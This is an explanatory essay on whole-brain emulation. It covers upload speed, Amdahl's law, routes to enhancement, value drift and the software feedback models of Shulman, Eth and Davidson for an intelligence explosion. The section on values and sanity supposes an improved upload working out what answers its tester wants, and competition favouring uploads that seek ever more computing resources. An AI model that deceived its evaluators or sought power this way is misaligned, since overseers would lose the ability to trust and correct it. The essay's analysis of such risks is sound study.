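A hardware overhang is spare computing power, while initial speed is how fast one upload can run on the best machine available. Suppose slow links limit every upload to human speed, but idle data centres have room for 400 of them. The population could jump from one to 400 as soon as somebody copied the files. Now suppose a company spends years building one machine that runs its upload at 1,000 times human speed. That upload is fast from the first day, but it can't multiply until the company builds more machines.

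The world's stock of AI chips is forecast to reach the equivalent of forty million H100s by the end of 2026. That would be enough computing power to run about 40,000 spiking-neuron uploads at ordinary speed, but enough memory for only about 400. If the uploads were simulated at the level of ion channels, the chips would have enough computing power for only four. Most of those chips are already in use, so the owner of the first upload would have to outbid the people using them.

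Whether there is an overhang depends largely on which requirement for uploading is met last. If it is computing power, the first upload will probably need one of the largest computers in the world and run at human speed or slower. If scanning brains or working out the rules of synaptic change takes longest, computers will keep improving in the meantime, and there may be plenty of spare capacity for the first upload. Neuroscience currently looks like the slower part, which makes an overhang more likely, unless other AI systems are using the capacity by then.

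### Hanson's thousandfold speedup

In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview about his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects uploads to run at a wide range of speeds, but "typically, 1,000 times human speed". He doesn't derive the number there, but it fits other parts of his scenario. He expects an upload's useful career to last perhaps one subjective century, or about five weeks of calendar time at that speed. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) reports that he also expects an upload economy to double in size every month or even every week. In that economy, the training of a worker at ordinary human speed would go out of date almost immediately. A worker at 1,000 times human speed could complete most of a career before the economy had doubled once or twice, or at least finish her training while it was still useful.

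In Hanson's scenario, retired uploads would run more slowly than workers. A retiree at ordinary human speed needs about a thousandth of the processing power of a worker at 1,000 times that speed.

The hardware for a typical worker would be expensive by present standards. A spiking-neuron upload at 1,000 times human speed needs 10^21 operations a second, or five of the 200,000-chip clusters, before any losses to memory and communication. An ion-channel upload needs 50,000 clusters. Hanson's number therefore requires either that a coarse emulation be good enough or that computing become vastly cheaper. He sets the scenario sometime in the next century, which leaves time for computing costs to fall, but the first upload may not run that fast.

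### What the speed would feel like

At a speedup of 1,000, a calendar day lasts 2.7 subjective years, and a network delay of a tenth of a second feels like 100 seconds. The table compares several speeds, and its last column is based on the three months that cultured neurons may need to mature before an experiment.

| Speedup | One calendar day | A delay of 0.1 seconds | Three months of cell growth |
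|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 29 minutes | 0.002 seconds | Under 2 days |
| 10 | 10 days | 1 second | 2.5 years |
| 200 | 200 days | 20 seconds | 50 years |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 100 seconds | 250 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | 28 hours | 250,000 years |

Sotala notes that even a mind running only 10 percent faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. Large speedups would also change how uploads live and whom they can work with. Two uploads running at 1,000 times human speed could talk normally from 10 kilometres apart, since a signal covers that distance in 50 microseconds, which they would experience as a twentieth of a second. If they were on different continents, each remark could seem to take a minute or more to arrive. That fits Hanson's expectation that uploads would gather in a few very dense cities.

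Working with biological humans would be harder. If a colleague took one minute to answer a question, the wait would feel like nearly 17 hours to an upload running at 1,000 times human speed. The upload could slow down for the conversation, but it would then lose ground to uploads that hadn't. Hutter imagines uploads giving people information slowly enough for a human brain to absorb. He thinks people outside a rapidly accelerating virtual society could for a while record what happened and study it afterwards, but would fall further and further behind.

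Uploads might not feel fast. If everything in their virtual world sped up equally, a conversation or a walk would seem to take the usual time, and only the outside world would appear to slow down. Their tools would seem slower too. At 1,000 times human speed, a ten-minute software test would feel like a wait of about a week, unless the test also ran on faster hardware. Chips used to speed up an upload's thinking couldn't also run its calculations, so a very fast upload might spend much of its time waiting for results.

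### What speed does not buy

A formula from computer science, Amdahl's law, describes what happens when only part of a job goes faster. Sotala uses it for programs that run on many processors, but it works equally well for a research project. Let f be the share of a project's original duration that consists of thinking, and let S be the speedup of the thinkers. The thinking shrinks from f to f/S, and everything else still takes 1 − f. The whole project therefore goes faster by a factor of

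1/((1 − f) + f/S)

Suppose a project takes ten years, with nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments, machines or deliveries. At 1,000 times human speed (S = 1,000), the thinking takes just over three days, but the year of waiting remains, so the project goes 9.9 times faster. If thinking makes up only half of the original ten years, the project goes only about twice as fast. Even a 500-fold gain would require thinking to make up 99.9 percent of the original duration.

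Beyond a certain point, extra speed barely helps. If f is 90 percent, raising S from 1,000 to a million speeds up the whole project by less than 1 percent. At that stage, shortening the year of experiments by a month would help far more than making the thinkers a thousand times faster.

The formula treats the split between thought and waiting as fixed, so it somewhat understates the benefit of speed. People with far more time to think would plan differently. They might study old data more closely, replace some experiments with calculations, or design one experiment to do the work of five. The main disagreement about the value of speed is over how much waiting this could avoid.

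### The argument for speed

Yudkowsky gives the best-developed case that speed could matter a great deal. He describes time as an economic resource that lets events happen one after another, which he calls "serial causal depth". Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so nobody could have invented the jet aircraft at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, however many people were hired. He notes that Intel could have afforded to double its research staff but did not try to produce new generations of chips twice as fast by doing so.

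For the same reason, he thinks an extra decade does more for science than a large number of extra scientists. In his judgment, the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although it had far more scientists in the later period. If he is right, one upload at 1,000 times human speed would contribute more to a long research project than a thousand at ordinary speed. But he admits that his comparison relies on a broad impression of many fields. He also considers another explanation, that research problems may have become harder as the easy ones ran out. A faster researcher would also run into those harder problems, and would reach them sooner.

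His other example is a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov played against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet. Kasparov won after four months. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but thousands of people together still couldn't match one slightly better player. Yudkowsky later noted that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which weakens the example. Uploads might also cooperate better than strangers on the internet, since a team of uploads could consist of copies of its best player.

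Yudkowsky agrees that the speed of thought doesn't limit progress in every field. Particle physicists wait for accelerators and astronomers wait for telescopes, and he says that doubling the speed of astronomers would probably only frustrate them more. Progress in mathematics, by contrast, depends almost entirely on mathematicians' thinking. He believes most laboratories are closer to mathematics than to astronomy. His evidence is that they close at night, whereas if instruments were the limit, somebody would keep them running while the researchers slept.

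The overnight test is less convincing for uploads than it looks. A laboratory that uses its equipment for eight hours a day could do about three times as much work by running around the clock, so a threefold speedup could use up the spare capacity. At a speedup of 1,000, the laboratory would have the same problem as the telescope. Some experiments also run overnight already, such as growing cells in incubators or leaving chemical reactions to finish, and a faster scientist would not speed them up.

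Yudkowsky replies to this kind of objection that nobody invests heavily in very fast instruments now because they gain little from them while human brains are the slowest part of research. Fast thinkers would make better instruments extremely valuable, so more money would go into developing them. This is plausible for robots that handle samples or machines that make parts. But somebody would have to build the better instruments with the old ones, and Yudkowsky accepts that this could hold back an early takeoff. The delay would feel far longer to the fast thinkers than to humans. He mentions laboratories that deliver made-to-order protein fragments within 72 hours, which is more than eight subjective years at 1,000 times human speed.

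He also argues that enough thought might open a shortcut. His example was predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. If a mind could do that by reasoning alone, he expected nanotechnology (machines built molecule by molecule) to follow very soon. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since solved much of the prediction problem, with a breakthrough in 2020, and the molecular machinery he had in mind has not followed. This doesn't refute him, because he was thinking of a superintelligence that would know how to use the predictions. But AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring in laboratories, so it didn't solve the problem by reasoning alone.

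Yudkowsky prefers to picture a fast human civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection, extracting everything it can from the information it has and constantly looking for quicker ways to act on the world. This is a better picture than a single genius waiting for an experiment to finish, but it still suggests that progress would be very uneven. Uploads might be centuries ahead in mathematics while biological research moved at a pace that people outside could follow. Yudkowsky doubts that faster hardware will be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, because he expects better algorithms to matter more. But he mostly discusses AI designed by engineers, and uploads may depend more on speed, at least early on, if nobody knows how to improve their software.

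### When only part of the thinking speeds up

Amdahl's law also applies when a tool speeds up only one kind of thinking. A software company might spend 40 percent of the time needed for a release writing code and 50 percent on other thinking, such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and working out why a test failed. The remaining 10 percent is spent waiting for customers to try the software.

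If a programming tool made coding three times faster and changed nothing else, the company would release software only about 1.4 times as often. Even instant coding would raise that to about 1.7 times.

A company staffed entirely by fast uploads would gain much more, because its staff could do all of the thinking at high speed. At 1,000 times human speed, they would finish each release 9.9 times faster. They would spend nearly all of the remaining time waiting for biological customers to try the software and report problems.

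## Would uploads become more intelligent, or only faster?

A faster upload can finish a proof or a contract sooner, but it can't necessarily do anything that a person with more time could not. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes two forecasts, an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion. In an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, a machine more intelligent than its designers designs a still more intelligent one, and so on. In a speed explosion, digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them, and so design the next ones sooner. Chalmers points out that, logically, either could happen without the other.

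He also gives an example that combines them, in which each generation of machines takes two subjective years to produce successors that are twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The first step takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. The tenth generation of successors would arrive about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year. It would be 1,024 times as fast as the original machines but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would eventually stop such a series, though perhaps far above human level.

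Speed and intelligence are independent partly by definition, because Chalmers doesn't count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. Hutter thinks the boundary between them is hard to draw. Many programs give better answers if they run for longer, as a chess program does when it searches more moves ahead. Others, especially programs that learn about complicated situations, stop improving at some point however much computing power they have. Nobody knows whether a human mind working on one problem for a thousand subjective years would keep improving or eventually stop.

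Chalmers doubts that emulation could produce minds more intelligent than humans without help from some other method. He calls a method of making minds "extendible" if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent minds. Ordinary programming is probably extendible, but biological reproduction isn't. He thinks emulation isn't either, because once a copy behaves as the original person would, making it more exact doesn't make it more intelligent.

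### The view from inside and outside

Hutter asks who, if anyone, would notice an intelligence explosion in a society of uploads. If the uploads and their virtual surroundings merely sped up together, the uploads would make the same decisions as before, and biological humans watching a slowed-down replay would see people of ordinary intelligence.

Eventually, even a replay might not help outsiders follow the uploads. Hutter expects uploads to compress their data to save memory, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise because it has no pattern left. Outsiders might then be unable to tell whether they were watching brilliant minds, ordinary minds or nothing intelligent at all, so their failure to follow the uploads would be poor evidence that the uploads had become more intelligent.

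The result changes if the uploads speed up but the world they act on does not. They would then have more time to think about each event, and Hutter expects their decisions to improve. But they would also receive less new information per subjective hour, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from the same facts.

Adding more uploads at the same speed has a less certain effect. The society might produce more inventions each year without any member becoming more intelligent. An ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and its quality.

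### Copying and training able people

The simplest way to raise the uploads' average ability is to scan only very able people. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Shulman imagines a state that scans only loyal people with high intelligence and relevant expertise. A laboratory could then fill every job with a copy of its best researcher. Shulman describes a project with the equivalent of tens or hundreds of millions of Einsteins and von Neumanns.

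This would raise average intelligence without raising the maximum. Chalmers counts a mind as above human level only if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which a copy of Einstein would not be. The copies would also share their original's blind spots, so the millionth copy of Einstein might add less to a project than one able person who thought differently. The ablest people may not volunteer, either. If early scans are destructive and often fail, the first people to be uploaded may differ from others mainly in their willingness to take risks.

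Training could improve the copies further. Shulman suggests running one upload at high speed while it studies a field, then duplicating it. He pictures a hundred years of study in eight hours, which would require a speedup of about 110,000-fold and therefore a very compact computer. At a 1,000-fold speedup, twenty subjective years of training would take about a week.

Training in surgery or chemistry would take longer, unless a simulation were good enough to replace real patients or materials. A brain may also have a limit on how much it can learn, or become less flexible as it accumulates habits, but no one has spent long enough learning to find out.

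Combining what the copies know is another problem. A hundred copies could each master a different field, but the knowledge would remain in a hundred separate minds. Sotala suggests that digital minds might package a skill as a self-contained module and share it, so that the others would not have to learn it themselves. He adds that this works only to the extent that skills can be separated from the rest of the mind. In a brain, a skill may depend on synapses that also store other things. Sharing skills would be easier between copies of one upload because they start with identical wiring.

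### More memory and new faculties

Sotala argues that extra parallel computing power might improve an upload's mind even if it couldn't make the mind run faster. The extra power could act like a larger working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. The upload could then follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in a decision. He supports this with studies that found a correlation between brain size and intelligence among rats, among humans and across species.

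That evidence comes from brains that developed with their extra tissue, whereas an upload would be adding neurons to a finished adult brain. The old and new parts would have to learn to interpret each other's signals. Researchers who have considered implants for the cortex, the brain's outer layer, think this would take days at best and more likely months or years. The delay would hardly matter for a very fast upload, but it would matter whether the new tissue made the upload more intelligent once connected.

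A more ambitious plan is to add whole new faculties. Yudkowsky proposed a codic cortex, which would let an upload see at a glance that two differently written programs do the same thing. The visual system does something similar when it picks out what stays the same, so that people recognise a blue object as blue in yellow or red light. Sotala notes that specialised systems usually beat general ones because they exploit regularities in their own kind of problem. A faculty for designing new faculties would be especially valuable.

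Uploads might also edit out common errors. People estimating how large a company will be in five years tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown. An upload might remove that habit, which would make its judgement more reliable without giving it any ability that a careful person lacks.

All these plans except the extra memory require understanding how the brain represents knowledge. Sotala therefore treats how easily minds can be modified as one of the main unknowns. Intelligence might rest on a short theory that uploads could learn and apply, or it might be a collection of special tricks, in which case each improvement would be a separate research project.

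### Random changes and selection

Selection could make uploads more intelligent without anyone understanding how the brain works. An experimenter would make many copies of an upload, alter each one slightly at random, test them all, and repeat the process with copies of the best. Human brains evolved through selection among random variations, so the principle is sound.

Hanson objects that brains are like tangled code, in which most random changes do harm, and that nobody knows enough to choose better changes. Defenders of the idea reply that brains are surprisingly robust. Some people function well after surgeons removed half of their brain, and even electrical stimulation, a very crude intervention, can improve performance on narrow tasks.

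The reply answers only part of the objection. Recovery from surgery shows that a brain can survive large changes. A search needs this, because it would fail if nearly every altered copy were broken, but it doesn't show that improvements are common. The stimulation results are more relevant, but a gain on one task may come with a loss on another, and neither result shows an increase in general intelligence. When a defender of selection raised the matter with Hanson, he was not very confident of his objection. He was more confident that any such enhancement would not change upload society dramatically.

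The search could also be slow, because testing whether an upload has become better at hard problems may require giving it hard problems and waiting. Suppose an experimenter tests 1,000 variants in each generation, for one subjective year each. If memory were not a constraint, the AI chips expected to exist by the end of 2026 could run 1,000 coarsely emulated uploads at about 40 times human speed. Each generation would then take nine days, and twenty generations would take six months.

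But a one-year test would miss a change that causes a breakdown in the tenth year. Testing every variant for twenty subjective years would be safer but would stretch the same twenty generations to ten calendar years. Experimenters would be sensible to start with emulated mice, so that they could learn how rare improvements are before altering a person.

### Joining minds together

If one computer emulates two brains, a programmer can link neurons across the two brains as easily as within one. Sotala suggests that digital minds could join this way and exchange thoughts directly. An upload trained in physics and a copy trained in medicine might then become one mind that knew both subjects.

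The links would be easy to add, but getting the two brains to use them would be hard. Each region of the cortex learns from experience what its incoming signals mean, so two newly joined brains would at first be unable to interpret each other's signals. Animals that sleep with one half of the brain at a time offer a partial precedent. The half that slept gains a memory of what happened only after both halves have been awake together. But those halves, unlike the brains of two strangers, developed together.

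A variation would run several conscious trains of thought in a single uploaded brain. In an ordinary brain, they would interfere because they need the same neurons. Software could keep a separate pattern of activity for each but store only one set of synapses, so each train of thought would remember what the others had learned.

Some uploads would refuse to merge because they wanted to keep their secrets or remain separate people. Others might discover halfway through that they wanted different things. An enemy could also sabotage a merger by offering a mind designed to damage whatever it joined. Even if the merger succeeded, the resulting mind might be no more intelligent than a committee. It would be a real advance if it could grasp as a whole an argument too large for any human to hold in mind.

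### Does efficiency bring understanding?

Yudkowsky regards plain uploads as "just people in silicon instead of carbon", and a fast society of them as more of the same. But when Hanson predicted in their exchange that engineers would soon make emulation software several factors of ten more efficient, Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could make it a thousand times more efficient without driving the uploads insane could also upgrade them. To discard 999 of every 1,000 operations, an engineer would seemingly have to know which ones are necessary for thought.

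Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed. Engineers could remove some of it, check that the upload was still sane, and remove some more. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, simulating spiking neurons instead of ion channels would cut the computation needed by a factor of 10,000. But discovering that a simple rule could replace a neuron's chemistry would teach engineers very little about how billions of neurons produce a proof.

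So the first thousandfold gain might not lead to better minds. Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing for later gains. Once engineers had simplified the emulation to the coarsest level that worked, to go further they would have to replace whole circuits with shorter programs that did the same job, which would require knowing what the circuits did. Hanson expected problems of this kind to be very hard, though he thought a rich enough upload economy might solve them.

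### Building an AI instead

Uploads could also write a new AI from scratch instead of modifying their own brains. Shulman asked Hanson whether someone who had studied the field for a century, then split into a million copies running at 1,000 times human speed, could really fail to build a superhuman AI in a calendar month. The copies would put in about 83 million subjective years of work, and they could experiment on working emulations, pausing a mind at any moment to inspect every neuron. Chalmers likewise thinks emulation would help people find an extendible method.

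The total is less decisive than it sounds, because each copy has only 83 subjective years and the project can't complete a chain of discoveries that takes longer than that. The uploads would also have to share chips with the AI systems they wanted to train and test. Still, this route avoids the hardest part of the others, because the designers can choose a structure they understand. But it may be irrelevant, because uploads will have nothing left to invent here if human-level AI arrives first, as the present difference in funding suggests.

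### What could happen to values and sanity

As an upload became more capable, it might gradually stop wanting what the original person wanted, a change known as value drift. Selection could cause this because a test of reasoning measures only reasoning. If a random change improved an upload's score by weakening its sympathy or its fear of consequences, the experimenter would keep the change. Chalmers points out that growth in one ability brings growth in another only if the two are correlated, which he finds more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. Nobody has shown that kindness would rise with test scores.

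Some changes to an upload's motives would matter more than others. People might still get along with an upload that cared slightly more about its work and slightly less about its friends, but one that kept the desire for power and lost compassion could be worse than a designed machine with no human motives.

Most random changes make a brain worse, so the search would produce many damaged people. The uploads who let this happen to copies of themselves would be those who weren't horrified by it, and they may not be the most careful about values, which adds to the risk.

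Values could also shift without any editing. Hanson argued in 1994 that cheap replication might make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. If one worker is a tenth of a percent better than the next and agrees to unlimited copying, employers might fill every post in a profession with her copies, spreading her values along with her skills. Hutter expects competition to favour uploads who want more computing resources, until most minds in society seek such resources and limit their hostility only where doing so benefits them.

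Uploads could also damage their motives on purpose. Sotala gives the example of an upload that relieves its grief by making itself believe its dead friends are alive. Afterwards, it may not want to correct the belief.

Shulman's remedy, in the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky, is to restore uploads regularly from saved states and let earlier versions test how learning and modification have affected later ones. This seems useful for small changes. After large ones, the earlier version would be testing a cleverer mind, which might work out what answers the tester wanted. Another proposal is to leave long gaps between rounds of enhancement so that the improved minds have time to find ways of preventing further drift, but this works only if nobody else skips the gaps to get ahead.

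Even unmodified uploads might go insane. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, and an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would live that long in about six and a half weeks. Yudkowsky warned of smart people who seem nice at first "all slowly going insane in the same way". Copies start with the same brain and often share a history, so if one broke down after 150 subjective years, the others might too. An owner could run one copy ahead of the rest as a warning, or restore them all from an early save. But restoring a copy erases what it has learned since the save, so uploads that relied on this protection couldn't accumulate centuries of expertise.

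The effect of isolation on an upload is also untested. If the first upload needs the world's largest computer, it will have nobody to talk to at its own speed. A small group would probably be enough company, since humans lived in small foraging bands for most of their history, but the owner would need enough hardware to run the whole group.

### Which form of superintelligence each route could reach

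Faster hardware alone would produce what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence. The other routes lead to different forms of superintelligence, and several would produce quality superintelligence only under conditions that nobody has tested yet.

| Route | Likely form | Condition for quality superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the ablest people | Collective | Cannot reach it alone |
| Decades of training, then copying | Speed, then collective | Cannot reach it alone, though the experts might find another route |
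| Extra memory | A modest gain in quality | Adult brains can make use of far more capacity |
| New mental faculties | Quality | Somebody works out how the brain represents knowledge |
| Random variation and selection | Uncertain | Improvements are common enough to find and add up |
| Merging minds | Collective | The merged brains think as one mind |
| Designing a new AI | Any of the three | The designers succeed, but the result is not an upload |

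Even a gain in quality need not lead to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers says an explosion requires more intelligent minds to be proportionately better at making the next generation. In his example of how this might fail, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would then level off at about 21 percent above its starting point.

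## How fast could uploads improve the software they run on?

Uploads could speed up their own research without becoming more intelligent. If a team of uploaded engineers found a way to run an upload on half the hardware, the same computers could run twice as many engineers, who could then look for the next saving. This is a software feedback loop, in which digital researchers improve the software they run on and so become more numerous or faster. The "within months" version of the forecast depends heavily on this loop, because engineers can change a program much sooner than they can build a factory. The loop could keep accelerating, or it could gradually stop as savings become harder to find.

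### The four-year series

The simplest argument for a runaway is the sum behind the four-year example in the previous section. Chalmers quotes a version from a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, who supposed that computing speed doubles with every two subjective years of work. Each doubling then takes half as much calendar time as the one before:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

Yudkowsky's calculation was about faster chips, but it also applies if better software makes uploads think faster on their existing chips.

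The series assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. If each doubling also required a fixed wait of one month, speed could double at most twelve times a year, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law. The series also has no upper limit on speed. Its most doubtful assumption is that every doubling takes the same two subjective years, since engineers usually make the easy improvements first.

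Suppose instead that each doubling takes g times as much work as the last. The researchers are twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes g/2 times as much calendar time as the last. If g is 1.5, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, about 1.1 years and so on, and the whole series takes 8 years. If g is 2, every doubling takes two years. If g is 3, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and growth slows down. So growth can keep accelerating even as research gets harder, as long as the work needed for each doubling rises by less than a factor of two.

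Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete, and Chalmers notes that he no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

### Shulman's growth model

Shulman wrote the loop down as an equation in 2008, in a guest post for the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He imagined a project whose uploads had just become good and cheap enough to do the project's own engineering for less than human engineers charge. From then on, the project would be short of computers to run uploads on, rather than short of experts. He defined three quantities:

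- s is the research done so far on emulation software, in researcher-years.
- h is the project's hardware, in arbitrary units.
- e is efficiency, the number of uploaded researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The project therefore has h × e researchers, and each adds one researcher-year to the stock every year. Efficiency depends on how much research the project has done, so

ds/dt = h · e(s)

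Shulman treated h as fixed in the short run and did not specify e(s). He said that steady doubling would need a very particular function, that improvement would "slow to a crawl" with a much weaker one, and that ten times the hardware would bring an immediate explosion.

A power law is the simplest function to try. Let e = c·s^k, where c is a constant and k measures how well research pays. At k = 1, doubling the stock of research doubles efficiency. At k = 0.5, research has to quadruple before efficiency doubles. The equation becomes ds/dt = h·c·s^k, and for any k other than 1, integrating it gives

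(s/s₀)^(1−k) = 1 + (1 − k)·t/T

Here s₀ is the research done by the start, and T is s₀ divided by the starting workforce. In other words, T is how long that workforce would need to repeat all the research done so far. Since efficiency is proportional to s^k, after a time t it has risen by a factor of

(1 + (1 − k)·t/T)^(k/(1−k))

If k is below 1, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If k is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69 × T. If k is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and efficiency becomes infinite at t = T/(k − 1). No real program becomes infinitely efficient, so some limit that the equation leaves out must stop the growth before then.

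### Ten thousand researchers or a million

Suppose people have already done 10,000 researcher-years of work on emulation software, about what 500 people do in 20 years. T is then one year if the project starts with 10,000 uploaded researchers, and under four days if it starts with a million.

At k = 1, the smaller workforce doubles efficiency about every 8 months and the larger one every 2.5 days. At k = 0.5, efficiency after a year is 1.5 times its starting level with the smaller workforce and 51 times with the larger. The table also includes two values of k close to 1.

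| k | Growth | 10,000 researchers: gain after one year | 1 million researchers: time to a 10,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slows down | 1.5 times | 200 years |
| 0.8 | Slows down | 2.1 times | 5 months |
| 1.0 | Steady doubling | 2.7 times | 5 weeks |
| 1.2 | Runs away | 3.8 times | 2 weeks |

With 10,000 researchers, the four cases would be hard to tell apart in the first year, but with a million, a small difference in k would determine whether the world changes in weeks.

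The row for k = 0.5 shows how a jump in hardware can cause a burst of progress even when returns diminish steeply. If a project jumps to a million researchers, efficiency first doubles in a week, and the next four doublings take two weeks, one month, two months and four months. Efficiency is up 51 times by the end of the first year, but only doubles again in the second. A project that started with 10,000 uploaded researchers and never added hardware would need a century to get as far as the million did in one year, even though its workforce would grow as efficiency rose.

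This differs slightly from Shulman's argument that diminishing returns may cancel out each improvement when the hardware base is small, while positive feedback causes an explosion when the base is large. With a power law, hardware changes only how quickly everything happens, and k alone determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. His conclusion could still hold for a function of another shape. The difference may not matter much in practice, because a fiftyfold gain in one year might be enough for uploads to outstrip biological humans, whatever happened in the year after.

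The size of the burst also depends on s₀, and it isn't obvious which research to count. If s₀ includes the neuroscience and computer science that emulation draws on, it might be a million researcher-years instead of 10,000. T would then be one year for a million uploads, and at k = 0.5 they would multiply efficiency by 1.5 in the first year instead of by 51.

### Where the jump would come from

Shulman expected a government to give the project a large share of the country's server farms. He thought this would allow many millions of copies to run at ordinary speed, since each upload would already cost less than a highly paid human. If an upload cost $200,000 a year to run, for example, a million would cost $200 billion a year, which a large state could afford.

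The economist James Miller described a less abrupt start in the same debate. Better hardware can make up for worse software, so someone eager to be first could spend $300 million to rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours. Miller guessed that the resulting upload might need ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. Such a project would have no spare hardware, so its workforce would grow only as computing became cheaper or its software improved, and could not suddenly jump a hundredfold.

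All the AI chips expected to exist by the end of 2026 would together have enough memory for only about 400 coarse uploads, so a workforce of a million uploads would require far more computers or software that uses far less memory.

The equation also counts a million researchers as a hundred times as productive as 10,000, though many of them would duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Suppose instead that output grows with the square root of the workforce, so that a hundred times as many researchers get only ten times as much done. At k = 0.5, the million would raise efficiency about 4-fold in a year instead of 51-fold. A thousand uploads running at 1,000 times human speed would do the same number of researcher-years of work with much less duplication and waiting.

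### Hanson's objection

Hanson accepted that the loop would start well, but he thought large gains in efficiency "would quickly get hard to find". He expected a few insights to bring large savings and most of the rest to come from many small improvements. In the equation, k would therefore start high and then fall.

Hanson's objection limits how far the loop can run, but it still leaves room for a large gain. A thousandfold improvement would let the same computers run 400,000 uploads instead of 400, if it reduced their memory needs as well as their arithmetic. That would change the world considerably, even if the loop stopped there.

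Hanson's best historical case is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. Engelbart assembled a skilled team, and in 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. If self-improving tools can take off, Hanson asks, why didn't this team? The tools apparently never made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thinks the team didn't take off because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

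But Engelbart's loop was much weaker than the one Shulman describes. A better text editor makes the same engineers a little more productive, whereas software that runs uploads twice as efficiently can double the number of engineers. Yudkowsky similarly replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor can use its output in its own work. A million uploads might also count as a large community, although copies of one engineer would probably have fewer distinct insights than a million different people.

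So Engelbart's failure is good evidence against assuming that every self-improving team will take off, but it does little to help us estimate k for uploads.

### Estimates from AI research

Nobody has measured how fast emulation software improves with effort. There are some estimates for artificial intelligence, because many people now want to know what will happen when AI systems do AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether such systems could improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware.

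Eth and Davidson call the exponent r. It is the number of times software capacity doubles each time the total research done on it doubles, the same as k in the simple model. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last at r = 0.7, but only 63 percent as long at r = 3. They also find that software can improve in a burst without runaway growth. If the first doubling takes a month, r = 0.7 still gives about a thirtyfold gain within a year.

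Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If a program's efficiency doubled every year while total research doubled every two years, r would be 2. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
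| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The figure for image recognition could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's figure of 4 is very rough. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by the 7 percent annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Efficiency gains also vary widely. On problems with large amounts of data, close to half of the families of algorithms hardly improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year. A method for simulating brains could belong to either group.

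Eth and Davidson then raise their best guess to roughly 1 to 4, because separate improvements can multiply each other and AI systems also gain new abilities. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for hardware that has stopped growing, which puts the threshold in the middle of their range.

Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This estimate already accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work and for the need to run experiments. They think there is about a 60 percent chance that AI would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten. Much of this speed-up comes at the start, because they expect the switch to automated researchers to make software progress about eight times faster immediately.

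The two sets of estimates are not independent, since Davidson worked on both and both rely on Epoch's data. Counting researchers is also a crude way to measure research. The estimates are a good reason to take a runaway seriously, but they don't show that r is above 1.

### Would researchers run out of experiments?

Most of the dispute about r concerns computing power. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and every historical estimate of r comes from years when their supply of chips was growing. Much of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates may have come from the extra chips. If so, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of hardware would soon have to wait for machines to run their experiments.

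Davidson and Houlden represent research input as

L^α × C^(1−α)

where L is the amount of thinking, C is the computing power for experiments, and α is a share between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5 and C doesn't change, a hundred times more thinking produces ten times more research. On this formula, extra thought can always make up for missing experiments, though less and less efficiently. But if every idea needs a certain number of test runs, then once the machines are full, more thinkers add nothing. The choice between these two assumptions matters more than the exact value of α.

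Forethought gives several reasons to think that researchers could make progress with limited computing power. As software becomes more efficient, experiments need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers with plenty of time could design better tests, catch bugs before a run begins and stop runs that have already answered the question. They could also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power.

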